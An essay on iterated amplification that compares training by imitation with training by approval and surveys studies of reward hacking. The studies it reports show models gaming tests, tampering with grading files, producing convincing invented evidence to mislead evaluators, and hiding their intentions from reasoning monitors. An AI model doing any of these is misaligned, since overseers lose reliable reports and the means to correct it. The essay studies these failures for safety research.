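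The objection refutes the claim that the two variants always train M to give the same answer. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that an overseer whom M imitates could, given enough computing, find anything that approval-based training could find. Developers therefore can't tell from a system's loss function whether it searches for approved answers. They have to know how the overseer chose the answers.

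Ordinary language-model training also mixes imitation with reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) discusses methods in which a model generates answers, a filter discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest with the usual imitation loss. The paper describes this as supervised learning weighted by reward. Unlike full reinforcement learning, it never pushes the model away from the bad answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 samples, about ten will be right, and training the model to imitate only those ten will move it towards giving the right answer every time.

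Supervised training on right answers is also mathematically linked to reinforcement learning. When right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, reinforcement learning tries to raise the model's chance of answering correctly. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that the usual supervised objective on the right answers gives a lower bound on that chance, so training that raises the bound raises the guaranteed success rate. In the derivation, u is the probability of an answer under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model that wrote the training answers. The bound follows because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u. For example, if the reference model is right with probability 0.2 and the new model doubles the probability of every right answer, the new success rate is 0.4 and the bound is 0.2 × (1 + ln 2), or about 0.34. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) cites a related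 finding by Davis and Recht that several popular reinforcement-learning methods with right-or-wrong rewards also amount to raising the probability of a right answer.

Imitating an overseer's unfiltered answers still differs from a search. An overseer who picks one of three carefully chosen plans applies some selection, but far less than one who picks the best of a billion random texts.

### Making the search smaller

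Dai also doubted that an amplified system could run such searches fast enough to be useful. An exhaustive search for an answer 40 binary digits long has to consider about a trillion strings, and each additional digit doubles that number.

Christiano compared the problem to the one faced by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games including Go and chess. AlphaZero can't explore every sequence of moves, so it explores a small part of the tree and trains a network to imitate the results quickly. The next search uses that network and effectively reaches deeper. In the equivalent Saunders described for amplification, the overseer would start by searching exhaustively through short strings. M would learn shortcuts from the results, such as which parts of the tree never contain a solution, and those shortcuts would make it practical to search for longer strings.

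Dai gave a case where this seems to fail. Suppose M has learned that the first digit of the solution can almost always be calculated from the question. The overseer now faces a string one digit longer than any M has handled and splits the problem into finding a solution that starts with 0 and finding one that starts with 1. M's shortcut gives only the first digit, which the overseer has already fixed, so each half takes as long as an exhaustive search. The overseer can't use the shortcut directly because it is hidden in M's parameters.

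Saunders proposed also training M to estimate how likely a partly completed string is to lead to a solution. The overseer would ask for this estimate for both branches and try the more promising one first. If M always chose correctly, a string of 40 digits would take only 40 choices. If M chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently at every digit, about one attempt in 68 would succeed, so the overseer would need some 2,700 choices on average, still far fewer than a trillion.

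This helps only if M can estimate which branches are promising. Saunders noted that it doesn't improve the worst case, and Dai pointed out that useful shortcuts can take many other forms, such as a procedure that turns the question into a list of guesses. Saunders thought M wouldn't need to pass on every shortcut, only enough to extend the search each round, but wasn't sure that this solved the whole problem. Saunders also warned that imperfectly learned shortcuts might cause their own alignment problems. Some searches will remain infeasible, such as finding a text that a cryptographic hash function turns into a given code. Saunders considered those outside the method's scope because humans can't do them either.

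### Skills that people can't explain

Dai worried about other problems that people solve without being able to say how. Someone may think about a problem for years before a solution suddenly comes to mind. Presumably the brain has been searching through possibilities using ideas and habits built up over a lifetime. The overseer can't break this process into subquestions, because nobody can observe it.

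Christiano replied, as he had for the cipher, that if reinforcement learning can produce creative behaviour, amplification can too, since the overseer can run the search inside the tree. The difficulty is doing this without creating a harmful optimiser. Saunders suggested that human creativity is usually safe because people's habits of thought steer them towards useful, harmless ideas, and because people can't consider very many possibilities, so they tend to find an acceptable answer or give up. An amplified system could use the habits that people can describe and limit the rest of its search, though its solutions would be worse. Dai doubted that such a system could compete with an AI that develops its own habits of thought through reinforcement learning in increasingly complex virtual worlds.

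Translation is a more ordinary example of the same issue. Dai imagined an expert translator as the overseer, with the task split into pieces so small that the translator can't see whole sentences. Dai could see no way to match a good translation program except by having the translator act as one artificial neuron in it, ignoring everything they know about either language.

Christiano instead proposed using meaning as an intermediate step. The overseer would consider each way to split a sentence in two, ask for the plausible meanings of each part, and then ask how those meanings combine. Other subquestions would cover idioms, grammar, and how similar phrases are used in a large collection of text. He had tried many such decompositions and found it very hard to get stuck.

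Dai objected that this method requires M to learn linguistics, which might be harder than learning to translate. At the time, machine-learning systems could translate but couldn't apply linguistics in that way. Christiano accepted this as a general limit on amplification, which can fall behind ordinary training whenever the subquestions require a skill harder to learn than the task itself. Dai added that linguists might all be wrong about some concept, in which case every human in the tree would make the same mistake.

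Learning from mistakes is also harder in a tree of questions. If a customer returns a bad translation, ordinary neural-network training adjusts every parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. In a tree, it isn't obvious which of thousands of subanswers caused the error. Saunders suggested tracing it back from the final answer, one subquestion at a time. Christiano preferred to record the failure in a store of past experience for the overseer to consult later.

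### Patterns found only by trial

People partly understand the internal structure of the translation problem, but some regularities may have no structure that anyone can use. Dai gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics could split the task into steps of a simulation, but those steps might be much harder for M to learn than a direct rule for predicting the property. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would first have to invent it.

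Christiano said that the overseer's goal is to find whatever allows a reinforcement learner to make the prediction, which doesn't have to be quantum mechanics and could be an opaque rule that works. He gave a starker example of a sealed box containing a random circuit of 20 logic gates. We can choose the inputs and observe the outputs, but at some point the only way to work out what the circuit does is to guess and check, however clever our approach to alignment is.

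When trial and error is the only option, Christiano wanted the overseer to "sanitize" what it tries by restricting how candidates are generated, evaluating them more carefully, or both. He pointed out that developers need to solve this problem whether they use reinforcement learning directly or let the overseer search inside the tree. To have reason to trust an opaque rule that works, the overseer would also have to reproduce or verify most of the thinking that the learned model does implicitly.

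Christiano didn't count every failure of such a rule as an alignment failure. Suppose an AI notices that pressing certain buttons in a certain order tends to lead to good results, but can't discover why. A human assistant who wanted to help and knew no more than that would also press the buttons. If this went badly, the assistant would have been mistaken rather than disloyal. This argument provides safety only if the AI is good enough at noticing danger. For example, if it can devise a plan that scores well because it kills someone, it should also be able to notice that the plan kills someone.

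### Finding better ways to split a problem

Even when humans know a way to split a problem, there may be a much better one. An imitator learns the overseer's decomposition, and its training doesn't reward finding a better one. Saunders thought training on approval could improve on it, because choosing a subquestion is a task that M can learn. The amplified overseer would rate how useful each suggested subquestion is, and M would learn to suggest the most useful ones. Over many rounds, M could learn to decompose problems better than the people who trained it.

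In the earlier derivative problem, the overseer first had the function rewritten as a polynomial. Suppose M instead suggests applying the rules for derivatives to the original expression, f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³. This gives g(x) + x·g′(x) + 9x², which at x = 1 is −1 + 1 + 9 = 9, the same answer as before. An imitator trained only on the overseer's steps would have had no incentive to try this. An overseer who compares approaches could see that it gives the right answer without expanding the expression, and approve it.

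This answered a question Saunders had about approval-based amplification. Saunders could see how a good evaluator could teach M to act well, but not how acting well would make M a better evaluator. The answer was that evaluation also involves tasks that M can improve at by search, such as finding the most useful fact about an action's consequences. Training on those tasks improves the evaluator, which can then train M further.

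The same process could train M to manipulate the overseer. A subquestion can seem useful because it exposes an important fact, or because it leads the overseer to a conclusion that M's training happened to favour. For a transit plan, asking "How much would the tram save?" before anyone asks about safety could influence the whole evaluation, even if every subanswer is true. Saunders thought developers might need to limit how far M's behaviour can move from the original human demonstrations. Christiano called searching for trees that do well in practice "scary business", because it brings back all the normal problems of machine learning.

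### What each variant could solve in theory

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares the abilities of different alignment schemes. Complexity classes group problems by how quickly the computing resources needed to solve them grow as the problems get longer. Hubinger soon updated the comparison with stronger results for several schemes.

| Class | Problems in the class | Schemes shown to reach it |
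|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in a number of steps that grows as a power of the question's length | imitating one human |
| PSPACE | solvable with an amount of memory that grows in that way | debate |
| EXP | solvable in an exponentially growing number of steps | imitative amplification with ordinary text; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling; market making |
| NEXP | checkable, given the right evidence, in an exponentially growing number of steps | debate with cross-examination |
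| R | yes-or-no questions that some program always settles eventually | imitative amplification with pointers; market making with pointers |

In *market making*, one model predicts what a human will conclude, and another produces arguments that change the prediction. *Pointers* are references to stored text that let a human pass on a document without reading or copying all of it.

The first version of the list gave both kinds of amplification only PSPACE. In that proof, the human simulates one step of a computer program and passes the program's entire memory to M, which does the rest, so the memory must be small enough for the human to copy. In the later proof, the human avoids this limit by asking for single details, such as the program's state after step i or the symbol at position j in its memory at that step. To find the state at one step, the human asks about the previous step. Step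 number 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write, so the questions stay short even when the program runs for a very long time. With pointers, the human can handle memory of any size, so imitative amplification can solve every problem in R.

The cipher problem is well within EXP, since a program can try every key. So in theory imitative amplification can break any cipher whose key is easy to check, even if the human knows nothing about codebreaking. But the theory doesn't establish whether the tree finds an elegant attack or simply tries every key.

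The results depend on strong assumptions: the human can reliably solve every problem in P but nothing harder, the model can be arbitrarily powerful, and the human can consult it during training. A scheme reaches a class if the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The answer is therefore guaranteed to be right only if we already know the model is optimal, and the human may be unable to check it. The proofs give only lower bounds, so some schemes may reach larger classes than the list shows.

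The equal result for the two variants is even less informative than it looks, because the proof for approval-based amplification relies on the closeness ratings discussed earlier, which turn approval back into imitation. The proof doesn't cover the case that made approval attractive to Dai, in which the overseer recognises an attack they couldn't have devised.

The results also don't show how much work any of this would take. If the humans in the tree asked one another three questions for every step of a program, tracing it back 100 steps could take up to 3¹⁰⁰ questions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. An optimal M would answer in a single call. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can build such a model, because physical machines can't solve problems outside P. Existing arguments for the safety of amplification are about optimal models, so the commenter concluded that they don't show that any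 system we could build would be safe. Another commenter replied that results about the optimum are still useful, much as a proof that an algorithm eventually converges gives some reason to trust it. The second commenter also doubted that P describes human ability well, since people can solve small cases of problems that are hard in general but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P.

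### The same optimum at a different price

Two training methods can have the same optimum and still perform very differently. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers can train the model on the choices directly, or they can first train a reward model to predict the choices and then use reinforcement learning to find answers that the reward model rates highly. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the same model under ideal conditions. The extra step can't add any information about what people want.

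They then compared the methods on a summarisation task, using the same data, starting model and optimiser. To use the reward model, they sampled 25 summaries for each prompt and trained the language model to prefer the highest-rated summary to the lowest-rated. This version did clearly better. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in this stage barely helped, so the advantage didn't seem to come from more samples.

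The best-supported explanation was the gap that Dai saw in the cipher example. Checking an answer can be simpler than producing one, so a model can learn to check from fewer examples. In summarisation, a much smaller reward model picked good summaries almost as well as one the size of the language model. Swamy and colleagues also describe a maze where a checker only has to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that finds the path has to learn which way to turn at every square. Both methods in the experiment learned from comparisons, so it didn't directly test imitation against approval. It does show that a method that learns to check first can do much better in practice even when the two methods are equal in theory.

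*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that spend extra computation on each answer. It proves that methods that use a check or reward gain more from it than methods that don't, such as training a model to imitate written-out searches that end in the right solution. Such examples can teach an imitator what a search looks like, but they don't give it a reliable way to tell when a search has succeeded.

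### Easy to check, hard to find, but not by blind search

Problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find don't always require blind search. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, an open mathematical problem since 1939. It concerns *polynomial maps*, which take several numbers and return new ones calculated by addition and multiplication. Some of these maps can be reversed near every point, meaning that two different inputs close together never give the same output. The conjecture was that any such map can be reversed everywhere by another polynomial map.

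In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable, found a map of three variables that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains that anyone can check this quickly. A short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it isn't reversible as a whole. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated July 20, within about a day of the announcement.

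Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish. A typical polynomial of this size has 120 coefficients, so the three that make up the map have only 360 to adjust. The coefficients of the map that Alpöge found are whole numbers between −12 and 12. There are about 10⁵⁰³ maps of that kind, so a search that generated random maps and kept the best would never succeed.

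Within days, mathematicians had found structure behind the example. Tao split the task into three requirements. The map had to be reversible near every point, send several inputs to the same output, and have inputs that can be described by three ordinary coordinates. The construction starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, and any one of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, much as 30 is 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6. This meets the second requirement, and Tao could then work on the other two separately.

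Arno van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, derives a counterexample using only elementary mathematics. Van den Essen began with x + x²y + x³z as one of the map's three polynomials. No component of an invertible polynomial map can be factored, but this one can, so completing the map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant would disprove the conjecture. At each later step, van den Essen made the simplest choice that looked likely to work and solved the resulting equations. This left one unknown, λ, satisfying 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The only solution, λ = −2/3, gives Alpöge's map in different coordinates.

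An overseer could split a search like van den Essen's into steps, each with its own equations to solve and check, so nobody would have to compare millions of finished maps and keep the most impressive one. M could learn these steps by imitation, without maximising approval for the final result. The search for a random 128-bit key can't be split this way unless the cipher has a weakness, because a key that is almost right generally looks no better than any other.

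However, both explanations came after the answer. Van den Essen started from a remark that one polynomial in Alpöge's map could be factored, and had worked on the conjecture since 1985 without finding this route. Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why one of the steps works. Being able to retrace a discovery in small steps doesn't mean a tree of humans would have taken those steps without knowing where they led. A system that searches widely may reach such an answer first, and its overseers may work out a safe route only afterwards, as mathematicians did within days of the counterexample. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) records that the counterexample already belonged to an infinite family by July 20 and had a geometric explanation by July 23.

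## How does training for approval exploit the overseer's mistakes?

In approval-based amplification, the training algorithm searches for answers, so the overseer doesn't decide which candidates to consider or when to stop. The algorithm tries whatever M produces and reinforces whatever the overseer rates highly, including answers the overseer has overrated.

### How one overrated answer spreads

The REINFORCE update depends on how far a rating is above the baseline, not on why the overseer gave that rating. An answer that earns an extra point by leaving out a risk is reinforced as strongly as one that earns it by being better.

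Take the two transit answers from earlier, where the overseer rates the honest answer A at 7 and the misleading answer B at 8. If M gives B with probability p, the average rating is 7 + p. In the simplest case, where M has one adjustable score for each answer, the average push on B's score is

p × (8 − (7 + p)) = p(1 − p)

When M gives B one time in a thousand, the push is about 0.001. When M gives B one time in ten, the push is 0.09, or 90 times as strong, because M produces B more often and training reinforces it each time. B therefore becomes more common, slowly at first and then quickly, and the push never reverses. Developers could easily miss the early stage. If they read a hundred of M's answers when B appears one time in a thousand, they have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it.

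Imitation has no equivalent step, because nobody rates the B that M produces by chance.

This is why Dai expected long training to find any weakness in the overseer. The 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling acknowledged the problem, but cited agents that had learned from a reward model without exploiting it in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Dai suspected that those agents lacked the computing power to find the exploits.

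*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* separates the ability to exploit an evaluator from the incentive to do so. It rates the incentive as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and for assisted-oversight schemes such as debate, but low for plain imitation and imitative amplification. The closest thing to reward hacking in imitation is copying the training examples too literally, which is fairly harmless. These ratings are judgements, but later experiments have tested the same contrast.

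### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared imitation and approval using the same models. They first trained one small model to copy people's answers and arguments about long reading passages, and another to copy correct programs. They then trained both further with reinforcement learning on a stand-in for human approval.

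For the reading questions, the stand-in was a model that predicted human ratings. One version was trained on ratings of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Forty-five paid evaluators then judged the models' work, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The last column below covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

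| Task and stand-in for approval | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate than before. The evaluators put in no less effort, and spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones. But the models' arguments had become more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Their programs had become harder to read and better at passing the kinds of tests people write.

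The imitators also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, so evaluators noticed. Evaluators still accepted between 30 and 47 per cent of the imitators' wrong answers.

When Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The main problem was therefore the gap between approval and correctness, which amplification is supposed to narrow by helping the overseer. The evaluators in this study worked alone under a time limit, so the results apply to overseers without that help.

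Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

### Supervised and reinforcement-trained models

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step computer tasks that had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or interfering with the grading. The closest comparison was between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mainly supervised, took a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases. R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 13.9 per cent. R1-Zero's rate was much higher in all four families of tasks.

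The two models differ in all of their later training, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained partly with it, and neither took any shortcuts on the standard tasks.

Every model took the shortcuts more often when honest work was harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks in which a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12 but the same shortcuts were available. The rate rose to 3.9 per cent for V3 and 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. The two Claude models reached 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, though neither rise is conclusive on its own. Amplification is meant for tasks where honest work is hard, so low rates on easy tasks are only mildly reassuring.

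Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model that learns good habits by imitation keeps them during later reinforcement learning. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. In one stage, the model learned to copy answers it had given when it could see the rules, much as M learns to copy itself with extra help in imitative amplification.

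They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded gaming the tests. On a separate set of programming problems that honest code couldn't pass, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat on such problems, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules on other tasks. These models still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike the coding ones, so some of the earlier training survived. But AI monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on the programming problems.

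In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for answering disguised harmful requests. The models that had learned the rules had learned to make excuses as well as to behave well. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. Developers can also limit how much later training changes a model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* and cut reward hacking from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent.

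### Flawed demonstrations

Imitation also passes on faults. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could earn its reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. The researchers could tell which it had done, but the reward was the same either way.

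When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then collected 15,599 demonstrations from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Fewer than 200 of these demonstrations (about 1.2 per cent) were cheats. The cheats stayed in the data because the researchers, following common practice, kept everything that passed the automatic check.

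After copying these demonstrations, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then made cheating the main strategy of several of them. Two, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in more than 96 per cent of cases in the final test. Some stopped using honest methods they had already learned. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate, however, stayed close to zero.

The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, nearly always interfered with the check, as o4-mini had done. A smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle instead.

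When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating demonstrations first, the same reinforcement learning left Qwen2.5-7B's cheating near zero and raised its rate of honest solutions to about 78 per cent, the best result among their remedies. This supports training by imitation before training for approval, but only if someone checks the demonstrations by a better standard than the one later used for the reward. Testing the imitator isn't enough, because its faults may be too rare to notice until reinforcement learning makes them more common.

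A model that learns to game one task can also game others. Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share in which the model had gamed those tests was 3 per cent after it was trained to copy the demonstrations and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle.

### Does the overseer have to be secure anyway?

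Dai asked Christiano why anyone would train for approval, since it seemed to require an overseer with no security holes. Dai thought this was a much harder problem than any the overseer has to solve for imitation.

Christiano suggested two partial remedies, keeping M close to an imitator and having Hugh and Arthur meet halfway, which he called "tricky but maybe helpful". But his main reply was that developers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses whichever way they train M. To compete with other systems, a system has to consider many possible actions at run time, after training, and choose the one with the highest estimated value. That search will find any flaw in the estimates. Amplification also combines the small amount of optimisation in each human's choices into much stronger optimisation, which could expose the same flaws.

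Dai replied that it matters who directs the search. An overseer knows which question they are trying to answer, so they can decide how to generate candidates, avoid those likely to trigger a flaw in the evaluation, and limit how many they test. The training algorithm can't tailor these choices to the question, so its designers must set safety limits in advance for every question. For a transit plan, an overseer could ask for three proposals based on engineers' usual designs and compare their costs. Reinforcement learning would try any text that M might produce, including text that no engineer would think to propose.

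The earlier example of a flawed evaluator supports Dai's reply, because searching there could help or harm depending on how many candidates were tried. But the overseer would have to know roughly when to stop, and competition would push them to keep searching. Christiano's argument applies to the extent that developers need extensive searches at run time. Imitation needs much less security for tasks that the overseer can do with little or no searching.

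*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also partly supports Dai, pointing out that an imitated human in the tree has a reason to avoid questions likely to make a helper fail. But it describes how hard any evaluator may be to secure. In 2022, researchers trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, but the attacker won 97 per cent of their games. KataGo had learned by playing to win and also searched ahead before each move, so neither skill nor extra thinking time had made it secure.

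### Checking harder

William_S's first hope was to spend more effort on evaluating each answer as training continues. Thaman found that better checks (stricter grading, protected files and less access to the grader's information) reduced shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent on average, while the rate of successful work fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. But these were known kinds of shortcut, and Thaman expects smaller gains as models learn to find subtler ones.

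Christiano thought an overseer that took ten times as much computation to run as M would be acceptable if it rated fewer than a tenth of M's answers. If each check kept needing more computation, the overseer would therefore have to check a shrinking share of the answers.

In amplification, checking harder mostly means consulting more copies of M, which may not remove M's biases. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average by the standards Epoch applies to people. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. Checking work can be easier than doing it, but copies that fall short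 of this standard may still miss faults in M's answers.

The copies may also share M's biases, because they are the same model. Suppose a human's plan deserves an 8 and M's plan deserves a 6, but M's copies add 3 points to anything that resembles their own work. They will rate M's plan at 9. Averaging ratings from a hundred copies will reduce random errors but won't remove the 3 extra points. Approval training will then teach M to produce more of whatever its copies overrate.

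The overseer could correct for such a bias if they noticed it, or use a different model to help evaluate. In the imitative variant, biased copies can still give the overseer bad advice, especially if asked to choose between drafts. But the training target is the overseer's own answer, so M gets no direct reward when a copy prefers its own style.

### Rejecting what the overseer doesn't understand

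William_S's other hope was to avoid accepting a bad answer, even if that meant rejecting many good ones. Dai suggested a version of this in which the overseer gives a low rating to any action whose reasons they can't follow. This would limit M to what the overseer understands, but the overseer would understand more after the next round of amplification.

Christiano objected that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that people rely on patterns like this all the time. By the time the amplified overseer could explain one of these actions, M would have found others that were even harder to explain. In an interview, he gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with physics nobody can follow. People who approve the design are relying on results alone, but if they always refuse such proposals, they permanently give up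 much of what the AI could do for them.

He also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" was a clear rule. Every action has some consequences the overseer understands and others they don't. An overseer who asks for a full account of them would have to reject every action.

Dai's version is safer than judging an action by its apparent results, but it doesn't remove the problem. People often approve of an action because similar actions have worked before. Dai described an overseer with a faulty detector for network attacks, who tries many defences and adopts one that happens to make the detector report no attack. The overseer could make this mistake without any AI proposing the defence, and an imitator would then copy the mistake.

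### Making the overseer more secure with each round

Christiano said he mostly hoped to deal with the overseer's weaknesses through *security amplification*. He measured a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. Security amplification would use copies of a system A to build a system A⁺ whose bad inputs are much harder to find. Developers would train a fast model on A⁺ and repeat the process. If each round made a bad input ten times as hard to find, six rounds would make it a million times as hard. The result might eventually be secure enough to evaluate a very large search.

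His proposed method uses the low-bandwidth overseers described earlier. *Universality and security amplification* outlines the argument for its safety. The first step would be to show that sufficiently simple questions are safe, and the second would be to show that the whole tree behaves well if each person in it does.

In Christiano's simplest example, an overseer fails badly on reading one particular phrase, and nobody knows in advance which phrase it is. An attacker could put the phrase in a question to an ordinary overseer. In the tree, different copies of the overseer would handle the individual words and pass on their meaning, with some random variation in wording. The attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, which should be much harder.

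A misleading argument is harder to deal with, because someone eventually has to judge whether it is sound. Christiano suggested that the tree could assess the argument, then review an abstract description of how it reached its verdict, then review that review, and so on. Some bad arguments might survive every level, but Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that an argument that survived would really be bad.

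He first published the idea in 2016. He later added that the general approach still seemed plausible, but that this method "on its own can't work". Even if it did, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those that training had introduced into M. Dai also worried that breaking tasks into small steps is like writing a computer program, and that people would make mistakes in the instructions. Another critic pointed out that a tree of such steps can carry out any computation, which brings back Yudkowsky's worry about harmful programs run by well-meaning people.

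Research on the idea then largely stopped. Dai later searched LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, and found only one passing mention of security amplification or the proposed method in the previous three years. Christiano may still be right that developers must secure the overseer anyway, but that doesn't make training for approval safe while nobody knows how to secure the overseer.

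### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer with no such weaknesses can still misjudge an answer if M has information about it that they lack. Christiano called the problem of uncovering this information *informed oversight*. For example, an overseer may be unable to tell whether M's picture is original, while M has information about which picture it copied.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. The overseer's rating of an answer is an efficient estimate of its true value relative to M if M can't predict any error in the rating. In that case, M's best way to get a high rating is to give a valuable answer. But if M can tell that the overseer will overrate some answer, it can gain by giving that answer instead. Arbital notes that this can happen even if the overseer is smarter than M.

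Christiano's example was an AI that protects a computer network and earns a reward when there seems to have been no attack. It could earn this reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. The overseer might see every bit that crosses the network without recognising that the AI had done this.

Dai asked how M could learn more than an overseer with more computing power and access to the same information. Christiano answered that training adjusts M on a huge number of examples, so M can learn patterns that nobody has written down. The overseer could look through the same examples but might not notice those patterns. The overseer needs to understand only the facts M has learned that affect how good its answer is, not everything about how M works.

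Imitation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Christiano said that an imitator's overseer would still need this knowledge to check for hidden goals, but wouldn't need it to set the right objective.

One proposed solution is to reward M for explaining itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considered a scheme in which M's reward is the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation. But M still gets more reward for staying silent if an honest explanation would lower the rating by more than the bonus. Suppose the overseer would give a plan 8 points without an explanation but only 3 after learning about a hidden risk. With a bonus of 2, M would get 5 points for explaining the risk, compared with 8 for staying silent.

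*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes punishing bad actions more heavily when they are less likely to be caught. If a forbidden action gains 10 points and a check catches it one time in a thousand, a penalty of more than 10,000 points makes it a losing choice on average. The check can miss most bad actions, but it must not flag honest answers as well. If it also flagged one honest answer in a thousand, the average penalty would be the same for both and would not steer M towards honesty. Khalifa and colleagues had an easier case, because comparing files revealed every instance of tampering. A penalty of only a quarter of the reward kept cheating below 20 per cent.

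Overseers could also read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In Thaman's study, the models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72 per cent of their shortcuts, often as a sensible way to save time. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have missed the other 28 per cent.

Khalifa and colleagues cite other researchers' warnings that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile and may decline as models get better at hiding misaligned reasoning.

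Rewarding M for reasoning that looks good could make this worse. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to hide their intentions, and they did not base their own rewards on the reasoning.

In imitative amplification, people can at least read the questions and answers that led to the training target, but they can't see how each copy of M arrived at its subanswer.

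## Can approval-seeking be limited without losing its benefits?

Developers who can't make the overseer secure can still limit how far M optimises for approval. Christiano suggested to Dai keeping M close to a model that imitates the overseer. M could then improve on the imitator's answers, but would be penalised for producing text the overseer would never write. Researchers have since tested several limits of this kind, and each is less safe than imitation alone.

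### Choosing from the best of an imitator's answers

One option is *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The system ranks the answers an imitator might give and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If q is 1, this is plain imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a search for the highest-rated answer the imitator could give.

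The method discards the lower-ranked answers and scales up the rest, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let D(x) be the imitator's probability of giving answer x, Q(x) the quantiliser's, and c(x) the harm x does, which is never negative. Then

Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q, so Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(x)·c(x)

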